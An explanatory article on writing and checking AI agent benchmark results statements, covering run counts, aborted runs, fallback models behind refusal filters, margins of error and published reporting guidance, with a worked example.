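Scoring the named model alone makes most sense when the score is used as evidence about AI progress, because a developer can tighten or loosen a filter in a day without changing the trained model. Anyone who read the July results as a measure of the model would conclude that Anthropic's best public system had become much worse at debugging in a month. People who assess dangerous capabilities have another reason to want the unfiltered score, since an attacker may find a way around the filter.

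But outside testers could not measure that figure for Fable 5, since they had no access to the unfiltered Mythos 5. The closest substitute is the score on untouched tasks. This estimate is reasonable on *Agents' Last Exam*, where the untouched tasks were about as hard as the whole set for two other agents, but almost useless on TxBench-PP, where only seven tasks were untouched.

Each rule also gives developers a different incentive. If refusals count as failures, a company that blocks questions about dangerous biology can fall behind a company with a worse model that answers them. If blended scores decide the ranking, a company with a strong fallback model can block many harmless requests and lose few points. Fable 5 lost more than 10 points on APEX-SWE and still ranked first.

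Reporting the refusal rate separately reduces both problems, because readers can see how often the filter intervened without mistaking those interventions for a lack of ability. Publishing both totals from the same runs, as Vals AI did in June and again for Fable 5.1, adds almost nothing to the cost of a test. The blended score is the better headline for a leaderboard that buyers use if the label names both models, since a buyer can enable fallback and get that result. It is adequate for a claim about Fable 5's own ability only when handovers are too few to change the conclusion.

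## Writing and checking a results statement

A results statement is the short text published with a score. It should contain enough counts for a reader to recalculate the score under a different rule, for example with aborted runs restored or the fallback model's successes removed. Most of these counts are already in the harness's logs. Choosing the rules early is harder, but it matters because a tester who chooses them after seeing the results can pick whichever rules give the highest score.

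### What the tester does

1. Write down the rules before the first run. They should cover the metric, the number of full runs, the time and token limits, the treatment of each kind of aborted run, the retry rule and the fallback setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends preregistration, which includes approving a draft of the report before testing starts. A tester can do this by writing the results statement with blanks for the numbers.

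2. Tune prompts and settings on tasks that will not count. The same guidance suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final score, but calls these percentages a rule of thumb. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the split would leave 20 to 30 tasks, and a score of 50 percent from one full run would have a standard error of 9 to 11 points. For a benchmark that small, it is better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere.

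3. Make a small trial run to find bugs, and label its logs as a trial. Without labels, a tester could later promote a lucky trial to a final result, or dismiss a bad final run as debugging.

4. Keep a log entry for every planned run, including those that ended early. It should give the requested model, every model that answered, the reason the run ended, the grade, the number of retries and the tokens used. If a language model did the grading, keep its logs too.

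5. Publish counts as well as percentages, with a total for each full run and, if possible, the result of every run on every task. With task-level results, a reader can calculate pass@k and pass^k or make a paired comparison with another agent. Full transcripts are more sensitive, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends removing attack code and sensitive tool settings before release.

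The table lists what a statement needs to disclose and how a reader should treat a score if an item is missing.

| Item | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and benchmark, and the test dates | Don't compare the score closely with later ones |
| Metric, including *k* | The score could be an average, a best run or an at-least-once share |
| Number of full runs and the total for each | Treat the score as the best of an unknown number |
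| Tasks planned and tasks counted | Look for a denominator that fits the percentage |
| Aborted runs by cause, and how they count | Assume that they could have passed or failed |
| Retries and human help | The score may describe more than one attempt |
| Fallback setting, runs handed over and successes among them | Treat the score as one for the service, not the named model |
| Rule-breaking runs, and how the tester looked for them | Give little weight to an unusually high score |
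| Margin of error, and whether it covers new tasks | Ignore small leads |
| Tokens and cost per run | A more expensive procedure may explain a lead |

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows why a results table should include retries and cost. The paper compared published coding agents on HumanEval with a simple program that called GPT-4 up to five times, raising the temperature whenever an answer failed the example tests. The program's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best published agent, and another agent, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as the program. A second program started with a small model and moved through three larger ones as attempts failed, so an accurate label for its score would name all four models. The paper recommends publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices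 change.

### A model statement

Here is a statement for an invented result.

> Model A (version 2.1), with Model B as its fallback, solved an average of 44.8 percent of the 100 tasks in Benchmark C (version 1.0) over five full runs. The tests used harness D (version 3.4) in October 2026. The agent succeeded in 224 of 500 runs, with full-run totals of 41, 43, 44, 46 and 50. The 95 percent interval for these 100 tasks is 40.6 to 49.0 percent. Forty runs, eight in each full run, reached the two-hour limit. The grader checked the unfinished work, and none of it passed. In 60 of the other runs, Model B took over from Model A, and 24 of these succeeded. Counting all 60 as failures gives 40.0 percent (200 of 500). Server errors interrupted six runs, which resumed from their last saved state. Nobody helped the agent. Two reviewers read all 224 successful runs and found no rule-breaking. The average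 run used 1.2 million tokens and cost $3. The testers set these rules before the first run and have published the results of all 500 runs.

### Checking a headline of 54.3 percent

A less careful tester could publish the same results as "Model A: 54.3 percent on Benchmark C". Even without the logs, a reader can tell that something is missing. One full run of 100 tasks always gives a whole percentage, and the average of five gives a multiple of 0.2, so neither can be 54.3. If the score comes from one run with no more than ten tasks left out, it must be either 50 of 92 or 51 of 94.

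Once the reader has the counts, the check takes three steps.

| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the headline (best run, aborted tasks dropped) | 50/92 | 54.3% |
| Restore the aborted tasks | 50/100 | 50.0% |
| Average all five full runs | 224/500 | 44.8% |
| Remove the fallback model's successes | 200/500 | 40.0% |

Restoring the aborted tasks is clearly right here because the time limit was part of the test. If the statement gave no reason for the aborts, the average had every task finished could be from 44.8 to 52.8 percent. A reader with task-level results could also check whether the same eight tasks aborted in every run. That would suggest the tasks were faulty or the limit was too short for them, while a different eight each time would suggest a server problem.

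Reporting the average instead of the best run removes 5.2 points of luck from the score. The run-to-run standard deviation is 3.4 points, so the best of five runs should be about 4 points above the average, and the run with 50 successes is not suspicious. The average still has a margin of error of about 4 points either way for these 100 tasks and about 8 for new tasks of the same kind.

Removing the fallback successes gives the share of runs that Model A solved itself. Without the handovers, its score could have been higher, since it might have solved some of the 60 runs that Model B took over. If timed-out runs still count as failures, that score would be between 40 and 52 percent. If the statement gave the 24 fallback successes but not the 60 handovers, readers could only narrow the score to between 40 and 92 percent, because Model B might have taken over every finished run that Model A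 didn't solve.

The same rules should then apply to any rival's score. An agent that averaged 50 percent over five full runs, with aborted runs counted as failures and no fallback, would appear to trail Model A's headline score by 4 points. Under equal rules, it leads by 5 points if Model A's fallback successes are included and by 10 if they are not.

### Which score to use

A buyer who will use the agent with the same fallback and time limit should expect about 44.8 percent on tasks like these. If the buyer's software leaves fallback off, so that a refusal ends the run, 40.0 percent is the better estimate. A buyer who wants to leave the agent unattended needs pass^5. The run totals aren't enough to calculate pass^5, but it can't exceed 41 percent because one full run had only 41 successes.

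Kapoor and colleagues distinguish these buyers from researchers, who want to know which changes to a model improve its accuracy. A researcher comparing models should start with 40.0 percent, which counts only Model A's own work, and report it with the range up to 52.0 percent. The researcher should not claim that a rival with an unfiltered score of 46 percent is a better model.

A safety evaluator wants to know how many tasks the model can solve at least once without its filter. None of the four scores measures this, but the counts give a minimum. Model A averaged 40 successes of its own per full run, so at least one full run had 40 or more, which means the model solved at least 40 different tasks. To find out how many more it can solve, the evaluator needs the task-level results and access to a version without the filter.

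Readers can also estimate how much reporting the best of an undisclosed number of full runs could raise a score. For an agent that averages 50 percent on 100 tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation is at most 5 points. Choosing the best of five full runs would add no more than 5.8 points on average, and choosing the best of ten no more than 7.7. Such selection alone could easily produce a lead of 3 points but is unlikely to produce one of 15.

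### Where published guidance agrees and where it stops

The guidance is clearest on statistical uncertainty. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a checklist with 13 items on reporting, including one on measures of statistical significance. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met every reporting item. MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, met the item on significance, while SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and WebArena did not. The assessments cover what the benchmarks' developers published, so a later tester can still report a margin of error for any of these benchmarks.

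Another item is the score of a trivial agent, which would be useful in the disclosure table. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were impossible, and an agent could pass those by leaving the database unchanged. If a do-nothing agent scored 38 percent on Benchmark C, Model A's 44.8 percent would be much less impressive.

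The checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks, and its reporting items don't cover retries or fallback. If an API is interrupted, it recommends stopping the evaluation and informing users. This keeps a service failure from being mistaken for an agent failure, but it is wasteful when a single request fails late in a long test. Resuming the run and publishing the number of interruptions gives readers the same information with less waste.

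Kapoor and colleagues found evidence that such details change results. When they tried to reproduce published agents' scores with five runs each, many of the published scores were higher than all five. If all six runs came from the same setup, the published one would be the highest one time in six, so one such case could easily be chance, but many suggest selective reporting or differences in the setup. They also found that agents on one leaderboard were scored on different numbers of problems. Three of HumanEval's 164 problems lack example tests. The developers of two agents, LATS and Reflexion, removed those problems, while the developers of a third, LDB, added the missing tests. Three problems can change a score by up to 1.8 percentage points.

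The newest general guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers more of the disclosure table. The network asks testers to document the number of trials per task, how they were combined, which provider served the model, and whether safeguards were on or off. It also asks for full logs. Agent evaluations are formally outside the guidance's scope, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to them. The guidance doesn't specify how to count an aborted run or which model to credit after a handover.

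More specialised papers fill some of these gaps. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calls for disclosing retries and human intervention, and warns against picking a single best run. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) recommends assigning an action to each kind of error in advance, such as retrying, recording a blocked output or marking the run as incomplete, and showing these events in the final report. It calls this a "fallback policy", which can confuse readers because the term there covers all error handling, not just a change of model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that testers should report how complete each run's record is and set minimum acceptable results before the runs. Setting a minimum of 45 percent in advance makes it harder for a buyer to justify accepting 44.8 percent later.

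The sources disagree on whether repeated runs should be compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models.

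A single run per task cannot support a claim about consistency, so Princeton's case for repeated runs is strong there. It is weaker for claims about average performance on new tasks, where adding tasks usually helps more than repeating runs. A sensible rule would require repeated runs whenever a statement claims that an agent is reliable, or that it leads by only a few points on a fixed set of tasks.

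### What developers disclose

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. Anthropic discloses several items from the table in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It states that the results come from each model's final snapshot unless otherwise specified, and it identifies whether each evaluation used Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, or Fable 5, with them. It also names Opus 4.8 as the fallback, explains how flagged requests are handled in the apps and through the API, and gives the share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs that fell back.

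The card's general description of its evaluations does not set a common number of runs or a common rule for aborted runs, so readers have to look for these under each benchmark. It also says that most figures for other developers' models come from those developers or from public leaderboards. These sources may use different retry rules or numbers of runs, so readers should check both before relying on a small lead.

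Even the name of the tested model can be wrong in a published result. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures for three benchmarks, FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench, that had labelled Fable's results as "Mythos". Readers of the original figures would have taken scores from the filtered service for scores from the unfiltered model. Anthropic also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on another benchmark, Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high". The card lists these changes publicly, so readers can trace which version of a figure they saw.

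Other developers also disclose some details of their results and omit others. xAI gave the number of answers behind Grok 3's majority vote but no equivalent score for the competing OpenAI model. OpenAI gave the number of tasks behind its o3 and o4-mini results on SWE-bench Verified, so readers can calculate how much the missing tasks could have changed the scores.

### When repeated runs cost too much

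Developers who can't afford five full runs of a long benchmark can still fill in most of the disclosure table. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that one full run of the agent SWE-agent on the original SWE-bench, with more than 2,000 tasks and a limit of $4 per task, could cost over $8,000, so five could cost over $40,000. With a single full run, a tester can still publish the number of aborted runs, retries and handovers, and can calculate a standard error for new tasks, which is only 1.1 points for a score of 50 percent on 2,000 tasks.

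A tester who also wants to know how consistent the agent is can repeat a random sample of the tasks, which is much cheaper than repeating them all. Four more runs on 200 of the 2,000 tasks would cost at most $3,200. With the original run, they would give five results for each sampled task, enough to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation for the whole benchmark and to estimate pass^5 to within about 7 points either way.

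The sample of tasks chosen for extra runs has to be random. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests additional runs where results vary, which helps in investigating an agent's weaknesses but can distort its average. Suppose a tester runs every task twice and adds three more runs only where the two results differ. A task that the agent solves 80 percent of the time would then average 85.8 percent, because two successes end the testing with a score of 100 percent, while a split result leads to more runs that tend to raise its score from 50 percent. The tester can avoid this by choosing the tasks for extra runs before seeing any results, or by leaving the extra runs out of the average.

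A tester can also save money on a comparison if the rival agent's developer has published task-level results. The tester can then run only the new agent on the same tasks and make a paired comparison, provided the harness, limits and benchmark version match. If the tester has no such data and can afford only one full run, the statement should say that the agent was run once. As Princeton University recommends, it should not present that result as proof that the agent is reliable.
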